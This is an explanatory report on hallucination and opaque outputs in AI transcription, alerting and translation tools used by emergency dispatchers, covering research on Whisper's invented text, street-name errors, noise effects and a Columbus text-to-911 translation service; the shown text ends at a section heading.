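# Hallucination and Opaque Decision-Making in AI Tools for Emergency Dispatchers

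## How an emergency call is handled and where AI tools enter

Emergency dispatchers answer calls for help, find out what each caller needs, set priorities, and send police, firefighters or an ambulance. They work in emergency centres, which Americans call 911 centers and US officials call public safety answering points (PSAPs). Larger centres split the job between call-takers, who speak to the public, and dispatchers, who speak to the crews.

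During the 2020s many centres began adding artificial intelligence (AI) to this work. Some of the software transcribes what a caller says, translates it or summarises it. Other software warns that a call may concern a cardiac arrest, or answers the telephone itself. All of it makes mistakes, often in wording as fluent as its correct output, and the dispatcher who must act on that output usually cannot see how the software produced it.

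### From answer to dispatch

In *Governing AI in emergency communications*, the Californian police chief Ramos reduces the job to four steps that have hardly changed since the 1980s: a person answers, types information into a system, sets a priority and sends an officer. Each step depends on the ones before it, so the earlier an error enters, the more steps it can affect.

Call-takers need the location first, because nobody can send a crew without it. Police1's *Smarter, faster, safer*, an article promoting an AI product, gives a realistic example of a call with wind on the line, panicked breathing, and a word that might be "alley" or "valley". Mobile phones have made the problem worse. Carbyne's *Landmark survey reveals 9-1-1 profession under unprecedented stress* (2023) reports that fewer than half of respondents could get an accurate location from mobile callers. Carbyne, a software vendor,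 ran the survey that year with NENA, the American association for 911 professionals. A crew sent to the wrong address may not discover the mistake until they arrive.

Next the dispatcher establishes the nature of the emergency. In Police1's *When everyone can talk but no one has the same picture*, Chris Lombard, who chairs the communications committee of the fire chiefs' association IAFC, describes this as a race for the minimum information needed to make a decision. Police need to know about threats and weapons, while fire and ambulance services need enough detail to choose which vehicles to send. A wrong entry sends the wrong kind of help, such as an ambulance crew alone to a stabbing where the attacker is still present.

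The call-taker then asks scripted questions in an order set by a protocol, and each answer determines the next question. In a medical call, the early questions are about whether the patient is conscious and breathing. If the caller mistakes a dying patient's gasps for breathing and answers "yes", the script can lead the call-taker away from recognizing cardiac arrest.

The dispatcher uses the caller's answers to set a priority, which determines how fast to send help and how much to send. Under-triage means giving a case a lower priority than it needs, such as queuing a heart attack as indigestion, and it harms the patient. Over-triage means giving a case a higher priority than it needs, such as rushing two ambulances to a sprained ankle, and it harms the next caller, whose nearest ambulance is now busy. A centre that becomes more cautious about under-triage will normally over-triage more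 often.

The dispatcher records all this in computer-aided dispatch (CAD), the software that holds each incident's record and passes it to responders. Brian Tegtmeyer, coordinator of the US National 911 Program, told Police1 that details in CAD do not always reach every crew. When a state patrol hands an incident to a city fire department with a different CAD system, someone may have to retype or relay the record, and one agency may not understand the other's codes. A doubtful fact tends to seem more certain as it is passed on, because the next reader sees only typed text and did not hear the caller hesitate.

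The dispatcher then condenses the record into a radio message of a sentence or two, and its wording affects what crews do on arrival. Cottrell and Hsiung, in *Is your dispatch center ready for the next wave*, recount the criminologist Hal Pepinsky's finding that when the dispatcher named no offence, the chance that the patrol officer would report one was practically zero. This suggests that officers seldom overturn the dispatcher's label for a call, but it does not isolate the label's effect, because some of those calls presumably involved no offence at all.

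The dispatcher often also stays on the line and tells the caller what to do, such as press on the wound, leave the building, or start chest compressions. These instructions depend on the earlier answers. If the dispatcher misses a cardiac arrest, the patient goes without compressions until the ambulance arrives.

In practice the steps overlap. A crew may already be moving while the dispatcher is still asking questions, and a motorway crash or house fire can bring 20 or 30 calls, some of which give a better description or a second location. According to Tegtmeyer, 30% of American centres have two positions or fewer, and 70% have five or fewer. In the smallest centres, one person answers the telephone, types the record and talks to police, fire and ambulance crews at the same time.

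### Where the tools sit

AI tools for dispatchers use two kinds of model. A generative model produces text or speech, such as a transcript, a translation, a summary or a spoken reply. A predictive model outputs a class or a probability, such as the chance that a call concerns a cardiac arrest. Products often combine the two. Tools also differ in where a person can intervene before the output takes effect.

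| Tool | Where it enters | Kind of model | Who can stop an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live transcription | From the caller's first words | Generative | The dispatcher, who also hears the caller |
| Translation | Throughout the conversation | Generative | The dispatcher, who usually does not speak the caller's language |
| Summaries and draft notes | CAD entry | Generative | The dispatcher; crews who read the note later did not hear the call |
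| Suggested questions or priority | Scripted questions and priority | Generative in products built on language models | The dispatcher |
| Keyword alerts | During the call | Predictive, or a fixed word list, applied to the transcript | The dispatcher or a supervisor, unless the alert goes straight to responders |
| Risk scores | Nature and priority | Predictive | The dispatcher |
| Voice agents | Answering the call | Generative speech, with a classification step that decides on transfer | Nobody at the centre, unless the agent transfers the call |

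CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published an overview of these uses in March 2025 and described AI in emergency centres as a decision-support tool. Metro Nashville had used live transcription since June 2024. In Hamilton County, Tennessee, software alerted supervisors to calls containing certain keywords so they could listen in. A centre in North Central Texas was testing a program that flags dispatchers who have handled several tragic calls in a row. New Orleans and other centres used live translation and transcription. CISA says this makes call processing 70% faster because no outside interpreter has to join. CISA gives figures for speed and workload but no error rate for any tool, and its cautions mostly concern data security.

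Two arrangements CISA describes weaken the idea that AI tools only support the dispatcher's decisions. Keyword alerts run on the automatic transcript, so a mistranscribed word can trigger or suppress an alert. Some products also send keyword-based notifications directly to responders, including real-time crime centres, the police units that watch cameras and data feeds. A transcription error can therefore reach responders before the dispatcher has read it.

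Voice agents go further by speaking with callers themselves. In Snohomish County, Washington, an agent named Ava answers the non-emergency line and transfers a call to a dispatcher if it classifies the matter as an emergency or the caller asks for a person, according to KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls*. The same company is piloting a second product there, Cora, which logs notes and addresses and suggests questions while a dispatcher handles a 911 call. A dispatcher who heard the caller can correct a wrong address logged by Cora, but if Ava wrongly treats a call as routine, no dispatcher knows there is an error to correct.

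Most centres confine voice agents to non-emergency lines, but AI is already used on some 911 calls. In the *AI and NG 9-1-1 Fact Sheet* from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, the New Orleans centre explains that it introduced its AI triage on 911 calls about motor accidents. NTIA's *Improving 911 Operations with Artificial Intelligence* describes a system for call surges that finds the area producing the most calls and plays a recorded safety message to callers inside it, while callers from elsewhere reach a person.

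Intrado (2026), a large supplier of 911 technology, holds that no AI system has the authority to send resources, close an incident or make any real-world decision without explicit human authorisation. A voice agent that ends a call without transferring it comes very close to closing an incident. For example, Taylor reports in *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%* that a voice agent in Craighead County, Arkansas, told crash callers to file a report online when an officer should have gone.

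### Terms for errors and reliability

A generative model hallucinates when it produces fluent output that its input does not support. For example, a caller might say that her father is on the kitchen floor, and the summary might read "fell from ladder". *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a real case from an Australian test of Draft One, a program that drafts police reports. According to the draft, someone with a hidden firearm had earlier threatened a woman's life, but on the body-camera footage she said that there had been no threats. The reviewing officer caught the error, but the case was closed and the officer had the footage available. A dispatcher has far less time during a call to compare a draft with a recording.

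The word "hallucination" does not fit the errors of predictive models, which are false alarms, such as flagging a cardiac arrest that is not happening, and misses, such as failing to flag a real one.

An output, correct or not, is opaque when the user cannot tell what it is based on or how reliable it is. For example, a dispatcher may see "possible cardiac arrest" on a screen but not whether the caller's words, a background noise or a faulty transcript produced the alert, or how many such alerts were correct last month.

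Four measures describe reliability. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of true cases that a tool or person detects. If 100 callers report cardiac arrests and the tool flags 85 of them, its sensitivity is 85%.
- **Specificity** is the share of non-cases correctly left unflagged. If 97 of 100 calls about other problems pass without an alert, it is 97%.
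- **Positive predictive value** is the share of alerts that turn out to be true. If a dispatcher receives ten cardiac arrest alerts in a week and two patients are in arrest, it is 20%.
- **Calibration** is agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of being right. Among calls that a tool scores at a 20% chance of stroke, about 20 in 100 should prove to be strokes; if only five do, the tool overstates the danger.

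Positive predictive value depends on how rare the event is, which the other measures can hide. With *p* for the share of calls that are true cases:

PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

If 100 of 10,000 calls are cardiac arrests, the tool with 85% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 85 of the arrests. It also flags 3% of the other 9,900 calls, which adds 297 false alarms. Of the 382 alerts, 85 are correct, or about 22%. If only 10 of the 10,000 calls were arrests, fewer than 3% of the alerts would be correct.

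Transcription has its own measure, word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words against the number actually spoken.

### Why dispatch is a hard setting

The arithmetic above is one reason. The events that matter most are rare, so even a good alert is usually false. A dispatcher who learns from experience to ignore it will be right on most days, but will also ignore it when it is true.

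A dispatcher also has only seconds to check a doubtful sentence, and spends them listening, typing and talking. An opinion column on EMS1, a trade site for ambulance staff, describes this load and concludes that software should take over transcription and data entry. The same load leaves dispatchers little attention for checking what the software has written.

Emergency calls often have poor audio and background noise such as traffic. Callers may whisper, shout, cry, speak a second language or hand the phone to a child. These conditions degrade the input of every tool that works from speech, and they are most common in the calls where a mistake would do the most harm.

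Finally, dispatchers seldom learn how a case ended. The call closes after the crew arrives, and the diagnosis goes into the hospital's records. Without the diagnosis, a dispatcher cannot work out which alerts to trust, and the centre cannot count the cases it missed, because they look like any other low-priority calls in its own records.

### How many centres use AI

The newest adoption figure, 42%, comes from a "State of AI in Public Safety" survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported it on EMS1 on 3 December 2026 and on its sister site FireRescue1 the next day. Carey's headline presents it as the share of 911 centres that are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The stated sample consists of people, though, and several may work at one centre. Without evidence that each centre replied only once, 42% is not a reliable measure of the share of centres.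 Carey's headline and summary do not name the survey's organiser. An older statistic, that 82% of centres were understaffed in 2023, has the same sampling problem, since the U.S. Fire Administration's *New Survey of Emergency Communications Center Personnel* (2023) traces it to 841 individual responses.

"Evaluating" can also include centres that have not switched on any AI tools. According to Carey's summary, respondents thought that AI should begin with transcription, non-emergency calls and translation, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human workers.

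Other surveys measure different things. Intrado reports that nearly half of 911 professionals use AI. PowerDMS's *New report finds public safety agencies are adopting AI* (2026), a vendor survey of 1,975 people that includes police, prison and fire staff, puts daily use at 23%. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* also gives a figure of 42%, but unlike Carey's, it refers to centres that did not yet use AI and were interested in doing so. Among centres that had adopted AI, one in four used live transcription, 19% used translation, and 10% were piloting automated triage or virtual assistants.

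The exact level of AI use is uncertain, but it is rising. NCJA's *AI bots help understaffed overworked 911 dispatch centers* reports that in 2023 the news service Stateline found fewer than a dozen localities, in seven states, using or testing AI. Rules have come more slowly. Half of the agencies in the PowerDMS survey had no AI policy, and 66% had given staff no formal training. The professional association APCO International announced a best-practice standard in October 2025 and formed a working group to write it, according to its *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications*.

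### The staffing case, and human error

Centres buy these tools mainly because they are short of staff. Police1's *How AI call automation can ease the strain on 911 centers*, citing industry bodies, reports that American centres handle more than 240 million calls a year, that non-emergencies can exceed 60% of calls in some places, and that annual turnover among dispatchers runs from 15% to over 30%. More than one in five new hires fail to complete their initial training, according to EMS1. The shortage also affects callers, hundreds of thousands of whom are left on hold each year, according to Mother Jones' *America's 911 system is in the throes of its own emergency* (2026).

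A non-emergency call can delay an emergency one because the same people usually answer both. In an informal survey, the vendor Prepared found that only about 6% of centres had dedicated non-emergency staff. The survey appears in Police1's *How this AI assistant can create situational clarity*, an article sponsored by the company's side. Before Snohomish County's non-emergency line had a voice agent, callers could wait 10 to 15 minutes. An agent that takes noise complaints can therefore free a call-taker to help someone with chest pain.

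NTIA's *AI-Driven Transformation in 9-1-1 Operations* (2025) calls AI a present-day necessity. That judgement rests on a symposium, four site visits and 14 interviews with 911 leaders. These methods can show what directors want, but they are a poor way to measure how often a tool is wrong. The staffing shortage may also be changing in character, as NENA's *Third Annual "Pulse of 9-1-1" Report Now Available* (2025) describes burnout overtaking vacancies as the top concern. The labour-saving argument for AI is strongest for voice agents on non-emergency lines, which save the most labour because no dispatcher checks each call. Transcripts and summaries save less labour the longer they take to verify.

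Unaided dispatchers also make grave mistakes. In a 1995 case of under-triage in Lowell, Massachusetts, a girl who was not a native English speaker whispered into the telephone while a gunman was still in her home. A fill-in call-taker never made out the word "shooting". Police arrived expecting an injured child and found the caller shot in the face and her three siblings dead. Ed Davis, who then led the Lowell police, said in a webinar reported by Police1 that AI "could make all the difference in the world" in such a situation. It might, but a whisper in a second language is also difficult for a speech model, and a transcript that replaced the missing word with a plausible one could have made the call-taker more certain of the wrong interpretation.

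## How speech transcription invents words and mishears addresses

A speech recogniser, the software that turns audio into text, sits underneath most of the tools that work from a caller's words.

### From sound to text

Whisper, which OpenAI released in September 2022, is a widely used recogniser, and many others share its basic design. It works as follows.

1. The software cuts the recording into overlapping slices, each a few hundredths of a second long, and measures the energy in each slice at different pitches.
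2. A neural network called the encoder converts these measurements into lists of numbers that represent each sound together with its neighbours.
3. A second network, the decoder, produces the transcript one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. At each step the decoder calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, using both the encoder's numbers and the text so far.
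4. The software normally takes the most probable token, adds it to the text and repeats the step, until the most probable output is a marker that ends the transcript.

The probability of a whole transcript, with words w₁ to wₙ, is therefore a product:

P(w₁ … wₙ | audio) = P(w₁ | audio) × P(w₂ | w₁, audio) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁, audio)

Each factor after the first depends on the earlier words as well as the sound, which usually helps. If a cough covers half of "breathing", the words "my father is not" make the right answer more likely. But the same dependence makes common words more likely to replace rare ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sound fits "Alder" better than "Elder" by 3 to 2, but that "Elder" is five times as common in the training text. Multiplying the two gives "Alder" odds of 3 to 10 against "Elder", so "Elder" has a probability of about 77%. A decoder trained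 to predict the next token from the sound and the earlier words makes much the same trade-off, though it does not do this multiplication as a separate step.

During silence or steady noise, the audio fits no word better than any other, so the decoder relies almost entirely on the earlier text and continues it plausibly, as a language model does. It should output nothing, but whether it does depends on whether its training included enough silent stretches with no text attached. Once it produces a word the audio doesn't support, it uses that word as context for the next, so an invention tends to grow into a grammatical sentence. The same feedback can also make it repeat a phrase over and over.

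### What researchers found in Whisper

The best-known evidence that speech transcription invents words is now several years old. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short segments of recorded interviews through Whisper in April and May 2023. About 40% of the segments came from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the rest came from a comparison group. The interviewees retold fairy tales, described pictures and talked about their lives.

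To find invented text, the researchers ran the same audio through Whisper twice. They then checked by hand the segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the true text. This works because invented text tended to change between runs, while correctly transcribed words stayed the same. The method misses any invented text that was identical both times, so the count is probably too low.

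Invented text appeared in 1.4% of the transcriptions. The researchers judged 38% of those harmful because they added violence, false details about people or places, or a false source such as a website. When one speaker mentioned a firefighter or other rescuer who might be coming, Whisper added a worker "who sustained critical shock". It also added a knife and several killings to a story about a boy and an umbrella.

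The 1.4% rate applies to segments that lasted about ten seconds on average. If the same rate held for emergency calls, and each segment carried an independent risk, a three-minute call would have had roughly a 22% chance of containing invented words.

Koenecke and colleagues suggested two possible causes of the inventions, pauses in the speech and Whisper's reliance on language modelling. There is modest evidence that pauses contribute. Silence or very faint speech made up 41% of the recordings from people with aphasia and 15% of the others, and inventions appeared in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. Within each group, the segments with inventions were only slightly quieter than those without (42.4% silence against 40.6% for people with aphasia). The coefficients of the researchers' statistical model, which allowed for age, education and other differences,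 imply that going from 15% to 41% silence raises the odds of an invention by about 28%, while ten extra spoken words raise them by about 75%.

Some of the invented phrases were thank-yous to an audience for watching, which are common in online videos. The researchers linked this to press reports that OpenAI had used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos for training GPT-4. Those reports concern GPT-4's training data, so they are only indirect evidence about Whisper's.

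By December 2023, Whisper invented text in only 12 of the 187 segments where it had previously done so, probably because of an update the month before. A random sample of 250 segments turned up one new case. Recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI produced no comparable inventions on the 187 segments. That comparison favours Whisper's competitors, because the researchers chose those segments for Whisper's failures, and another recogniser might fail on different audio. None of these rates can be used as the error rate of a product that a centre buys in 2026.

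### Mishearing, omission and invention

A mishearing replaces a word with one that sounds similar. *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (Frieske and Shi, 2024) gives the example of "millimeter roughly" transcribed as "miller made her roughly". Readers can often correct such errors because the wrong words make no sense in context. A misheard address is more dangerous because it can look correct, as when "Alder Street" becomes "Elder Street".

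When a speech recogniser omits words, the transcript shows no gap. The missing text can be a single "not" or everything after a certain moment. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) first tried Microsoft's default recogniser on people with aphasia. It stopped transcribing during their long pauses, so they had to switch to a continuous version. A caller who falls silent while an intruder walks past the door may pause for just as long.

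Invented words have no basis in the audio. In one of Frieske and Shi's examples, a remark about a Captain Lake's appearance was transcribed as several lines of dialogue about a girl called Annabel. A dispatcher would notice such a large change of subject. Whisper's inventions in the interviews were harder to catch because they usually followed an accurate transcription of what the person had said, and a reader who has just checked one sentence has little reason to doubt the next.

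### Word error rate and what it hides

Word error rate (WER) combines all three errors into one number by comparing the transcript with a correct version typed by a person:

WER = (S + D + I) ÷ N × 100%

S is the number of words substituted, D the number deleted, I the number inserted, and N the number actually spoken. If a caller says "Send help to 412 Alder Street my father is not breathing", N is 11, counting "412" as one word.

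| Error in the transcript | Count | WER | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Elder" for "Alder" | 1 substitution | 9% | The crew goes to the wrong street |
| "not" missing | 1 deletion | 9% | The father appears to be breathing |
| "dad" for "father" | 1 substitution | 9% | None |
| "he fell off a ladder" added | 5 insertions | 45% | The dispatcher treats a cardiac arrest as a fall |

The formula gives the two potentially fatal errors the same score as the harmless one. The five invented words score worse only because this sentence is short. In a 500-word call, they would add just 1%.

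Counting wrong letters instead of wrong words makes the problem worse in this example. Turning "Alder" into "Elder" takes one single-letter change, while turning "father" into "dad" takes five, so the harmless error gets the worst score of the three.

Frieske and Shi tested whether word error rate (WER) can reveal that a speech recogniser tends to invent text. They trained one model on 360 hours of audiobooks with correct transcripts, and four more on the same material plus recordings paired with unrelated sentences, mismatched in a different way for each model. One of these four had a WER of 6.99% on clear speech, slightly better than the properly trained model's 7.27%, although it did worse on harder speech (17.61% against 15.65%). Only one of the four stood out clearly by its WER. They therefore propose adding random noise to the start of a recording and counting how many acceptable transcripts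 turn into fluent nonsense. They conclude that this test can distinguish models with similar WERs. Because the four models were deliberately trained on faulty data, the experiment shows that WER can miss a tendency to invent text, but it does not estimate how often commercial products do so. Atwany, Waheed and colleagues likewise argue in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* that word and character error rates often fail to reflect fabricated output.

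Recognisers with different designs can also have nearly the same WER but make quite different errors. *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* (Srivastava, Chou and colleagues, 2024) compared Whisper with recognisers from Nvidia's NeMo family on Chicago police radio. On the development set, Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 51.4% and a large NeMo transducer model had 50.8%. For every 100 words spoken, Whisper replaced about 26, dropped 11 and added 14. The transducer replaced about 20, dropped 28 and added 3. A transducer works through the audio slice by slice and can output a "blank" wherever there is no new text, which leaves it less room to continue the text freely. The difference fits the account of decoders given above but does not prove it, because the models also had very different training data and many of the added words are probably trivial ones such as "and".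 Both transcripts would be a problem for a dispatcher, since Whisper's includes more words that nobody said and the transducer's omits more than a quarter of what people did say.

In 2026, Mei and colleagues, who include everyone who wrote the Whisper study, found that the ranking of speech recognisers can depend on how testers clean the transcripts. Before calculating word error rate (WER), testers clean both the reference and machine transcripts, for example by removing "um", half-finished words or repetitions. On speech from people with aphasia, Whisper significantly outperformed Amazon's recogniser after light cleaning, but Amazon's significantly outperformed Whisper after heavy cleaning. A vendor can therefore improve its rank by choosing a favourable cleaning method. This choice could matter a good deal for emergency calls, because frightened callers often repeat themselves and break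 off mid-word.

The 2026 paper also found that all six services it tested had a WER 6 to 10 percentage points higher for people with aphasia than for the comparison group. Microsoft's rose from 9% to 17%, and Rev AI's, the lowest of the six, rose from 6% to 12%. The average WER across services was 30.5% for people with global aphasia, the most severe form. Whisper ranked third on the mildest form and last on the most severe, so an overall ranking would mislead a centre that cared most about callers with badly impaired speech, who may include people calling during a stroke.

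In this study too, recordings with more silence had more transcription errors. Word error rate (WER) rose by 0.2 points with each additional percentage point of silence, so a recording that was 50% silent would have a WER about 8 points higher than one that was 10% silent. The researchers recommend that testers publish several measures, including a separate hallucination rate. They collected their transcripts in October 2023, and Google has since replaced the model they tested, so the size of the gaps may have changed.

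### Street names

Three of the studies are closer to the work of an emergency centre than those using interviews or audiobooks. One covers police radio, *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That* (Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues, 2026) covers street names, and *Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues* (Moser, Stanic and Sariyar) covers German ambulance work. None of the six studies below used recordings of emergency callers.

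| Study | Speech | Real emergency work? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Volunteers reading out "I'm on" and a street name | No, scripted |
| Moser and colleagues | Artificial voices reading ambulance dialogues, with added noise | No, simulated |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Radio traffic among Chicago police officers and dispatchers | Yes, but no callers |
| Koenecke and colleagues | Interviews with people with and without aphasia | No |
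| Mei and colleagues | Interviews from the same archive | No |
| Frieske and Shi | Mainly audiobooks | No |

Zhou and colleagues recruited 78 people online, with a wide range of first languages, and asked each to record 29 San Francisco street names. That produced 2,262 recordings of phrases such as "I'm on Alemany". The researchers ran them through 15 models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft, and counted reasonable alternative spellings as correct, such as "Servantes" for "Cervantes". On average, the models got the street name wrong 44% of the time. Together AI's *How speech models fail where it matters the most* (2026), a company post about the same research, gives an average of 39%.

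General accuracy was a poor guide to how well Whisper-Large transcribed street names. According to the Together AI post, the model had a word error rate of 14% on general speech but got 27% of street names wrong. A short phrase gives the decoder almost no context, and a street name may be rare in the model's training data or have a local pronunciation.

The models correctly transcribed 46% of the street names spoken by people whose main language was not English, against 64% for people who spoke only English. When the researchers looked up the wrong names on a map, the resulting destinations were on average 2.40 miles from the right place for the first group and 1.26 miles for the second. They estimated the cost of these detours for taxis, but an ambulance sent using the same transcript would also lose time.

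These error rates probably overstate how often a centre would send a crew to the wrong street. A real caller also gives a house number or a landmark, the telephone supplies at least a rough position, and the call-taker hears the name and can read it back. The mapping software in CAD will reject a street that does not exist, but it will accept a wrong name that matches another street in the city. On the other hand, the volunteers were reading a script and were not in danger, so their speech was probably easier to transcribe than a real caller's.

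Zhou and colleagues also tested a remedy. They used a voice-cloning program to generate sentences in 16 languages, each containing an English street name, such as "Estoy en Washington", then extracted the names to get a range of pronunciations. They gave Whisper-base, a small version of the model, further training (fine-tuning) on fewer than 1,000 of these clips. Accuracy for people whose main language was not English rose by nearly 60% relative to the original model. When the extra training did not include the test names, overall accuracy rose only from just over 40% to 46%. The method therefore looks most useful to a centre that trains on its own list of streets, which cities often publish, and keeps the list up to date. Even a 60% relative gain on a base of about 40% would leave roughly a third of names wrong.

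### Background noise

Moser and colleagues tested how noise affects speech recognition. They had a speech program read aloud 99 invented German dialogues about emergency patients, then mixed each one with four kinds of noise at five levels of loudness. They ran the resulting 1,980 recordings through six recognisers.

Noise made little difference until it was nearly as loud as the speech. Compared with the quietest setting, the word error rate rose by 1.8 percentage points when the speech was 8 decibels louder than the noise, by 6.2 points when it was 3 decibels louder, and by 19.6 points when the noise was 2 decibels louder than the speech. A tool that performs well in a demonstration, or on most of a day's calls, can therefore fail suddenly on a noisy one.

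The type of noise also mattered. A crowded indoor space such as a railway station added 7.9 points compared with road traffic, while the inside of an ambulance added 1.9. Background chatter added only 0.7, which surprised the researchers. Other voices on a call could still cause errors, because the chatter in the test was the murmur of a restaurant or household. A relative shouting answers beside the telephone produces clear words that a recogniser may attribute to the caller.

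Some of the errors in crowd noise were clinically serious. "Intravenous" became "intranasal", which changes how a patient receives a drug, and "oxygen mask" became "oxygen mass". To capture such errors, the researchers calculated a separate error rate for medical terms, which rose by 16.7 points at the loudest setting. Their list of terms covers diagnoses, procedures and drugs, because they were testing software that fills in paramedics' forms. It leaves out everyday expressions that callers use, such as "collapsed", "no pulse" and "short of breath", so a dispatch centre would have to rewrite the list before adopting this measure.

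They also scored how closely each transcript matched the meaning of the original, with 1 as a perfect match. This score fell by only 0.041 at the loudest setting, which they take to mean that the core meaning survived. The score looks too forgiving for dispatch. Each dialogue ran to about 1,670 words, and losing one "not" hardly changes the overall meaning of a text that long. RescueSpeech, the weakest recogniser in the test, had a WER 52 points above the best one but still lost only 0.08 on this scale.

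RescueSpeech failed even though its developers had adapted it specifically to rescue work, but they had only about 1.6 hours of suitable recordings. The best performer, a Swiss commercial system called recapp, also builds on Whisper, but its makers fine-tuned it on several thousand hours of Swiss and standard German. If a vendor says it trained a product on emergency speech, that means little unless it also says how many hours of recordings it used and how varied the speakers were.

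Artificial voices do not hesitate, cry or gasp, and Moser and colleagues expect that distress, impaired speech and poor microphones would raise error rates in real use.

### Police radio and the missing "unintelligible"

Unlike the German test, recordings of Chicago police radio reflect real working conditions. Srivastava and colleagues collected about 62,000 transmissions, totaling 46 hours, and had people transcribe them. Whisper large-v2 has a word error rate of 2.7% on a standard set of audiobook recordings and 36.4% on recorded meetings. On the police radio, its error rate was 50.0%. The best model the researchers tested without adapting it, from the NeMo family, had an error rate of 47.5%.

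Fine-tuning a NeMo model on 33 hours of the radio recordings brought the figure down to 27.3%. That is close to the disagreement between people on this material, where professional transcribers' versions differed from other people's by a median of 25.9%, although they had the advantage of hearing longer stretches of audio. The fine-tuned model did almost as well, at about 30%, on two dispatch zones absent from its training. Estimated audio quality was only weakly linked to errors, and the researchers doubt that cleaning up the sound would help much.

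The unadapted models had particular trouble with numbers, which is a problem for transcribing house and apartment numbers. Whisper's most frequent confusions included writing "twenty" when an officer had said "two", "thirty" for "three", and "sixty" for "six". Some of these errors may be artefacts of the test, because the researchers converted digits back into words before scoring, which can turn "1234" into "twelve thirty-four" even when the officer said each digit separately.

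The human transcribers could mark a passage as unintelligible, and they did so in about 13% of transmissions. Whisper and the NeMo models had no such marker, so when static obscured speech, they could only output words or leave them out, without showing that anything was inaudible. The researchers also built their own models with the marker, but these often used it in place of clear words such as "four" and "two". A model that blanks out house numbers is not a finished solution, but its mistakes are at least visible. A dispatcher who reads "412 [unintelligible] Street" will ask the caller again, but would have no reason to do so if the model had output a wrong name, such as "412 Elder Street".

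## Errors in machine translation between callers and dispatchers

A dispatcher who hears a caller say "Alder" can correct a transcript that reads "Elder". If the caller speaks Nepali and software translates, a dispatcher who doesn't speak Nepali can't catch errors this way, and the caller may not know enough English to catch them either.

### How an error passes through unseen

Machine translation of an exchange has three steps.

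1. The software detects the language. It compares the letters and letter sequences in the message with patterns it has learned for each language it supports, and picks the most probable match.
2. A translation model turns the message into English. Like a speech decoder, it can write fluent English even when it has misread the original.
3. The dispatcher replies in English, and the software translates the reply into the language it detected in step 1.

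Voice calls add speech recognition at the start, with all the errors it makes, and usually a synthetic voice at the end.

If the software detects the wrong language, translation gets worse in both directions. Language is hardest to detect in short messages, because a text with only a name and a house number looks much the same in dozens of languages.

A wrong translation can be hard to notice. Suppose a woman texts that her husband has collapsed and is not breathing, and the translation leaves out "not". The dispatcher reads that an unconscious man is breathing and tells her to roll him onto his side. The software translates this instruction correctly and she follows it, so her husband gets no chest compressions. Neither notices the error, because each has read a sensible message in their own language.

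Small error rates also add up over a conversation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software detects the language correctly 98% of the time and translates each message faithfully 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, a ten-message exchange has a 0.98 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 59%, chance of containing none. Many of the errors would be harmless, but neither the caller nor the dispatcher could tell which ones.

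### The Ohio text-to-911 service

In April 2025, Columbus, Ohio, began automatically translating text messages sent to 911. The city promised "accurate, actionable translations in 55 languages" in *Columbus Introduces New 911 Capabilities* (2025). Intrado, the supplier, advertises that the system detects dialects as well as languages.

Court, Downing and Elsner (2026) almost certainly examined this service in *LLMs in the Real World*. They do not name the city, but they quote a phrase about callers who cannot speak safely, and WOSU's *Columbus rolls out 911 software that translates texts from 55 languages* (2025) attributes that phrase to the mayor of Columbus. Court and Elsner work at Ohio State University, and Downing leads a team of advocates for refugees and immigrants who are victims of crime.

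Court and Downing visited the centre in late September 2025 with two colleagues, a native Arabic speaker and a native Nepali speaker. The group had prepared phrases from real text messages, with typing errors, abbreviations, idioms, dialect words and mixed languages, and both colleagues had problems during the visit.

The service supported only Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in news reports and official documents. Arabic speakers rarely text in it. For "now", an Egyptian and a Syrian would normally write different words, and neither would use the formal one. The software had clear difficulty with dialect words and spellings. Intrado's claim about dialects could still be true, since software can detect a dialect without being able to translate it.

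The service recognised Nepali only in Devanagari, the script also used for Hindi. Most Nepali speakers in the area belong to the Bhutanese-Nepali community, whose members text almost exclusively in Latin letters. The Nepali-speaking colleague was unsure how to use a Devanagari keyboard and could not find all the symbols he needed. Even someone who could type the script would have needed AT&T, the only telephone company that carried messages in non-Latin scripts to the service.

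Some of the county's most common languages were missing from the list of 55. Court and colleagues had to ask the centre for the list because no press coverage had included it. Andrews notes in *AI and multimedia transform Columbus 911* that Columbus has one of the largest Somali communities in the United States. But a Somali resident could not have learned from the press coverage whether the service handled Somali.

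The centre's staff knew little more about the software's accuracy. Their supplier used Microsoft's Azure platform to detect and translate languages, and Microsoft gave no access to the model or its training data. Residents had helped test the system, according to WCMH's *Columbus launches multi lingual video enhanced 911 system*, but the supplier had given the staff no evaluation data. No human translator checked the output during or after an exchange. The supplier's representative said the tool was meant to shorten response times for people with limited English, but nobody was measuring whether it did.

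Court and colleagues identified kinds of failure but did not measure how often they occur. They tested two of the 55 languages and did not compare the service with interpreters. They were not invited to run a statistical study, and the service had handled too few exchanges to support one. Despite repeated attempts, they could not confirm which kind of model the service used, so the term "LLMs" (large language models) in their title may not apply to it. Their evidence still shows that "supports Arabic" and "supports Nepali" were misleading descriptions for most of the local people who would rely on that support.

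### Telling callers that a machine is translating

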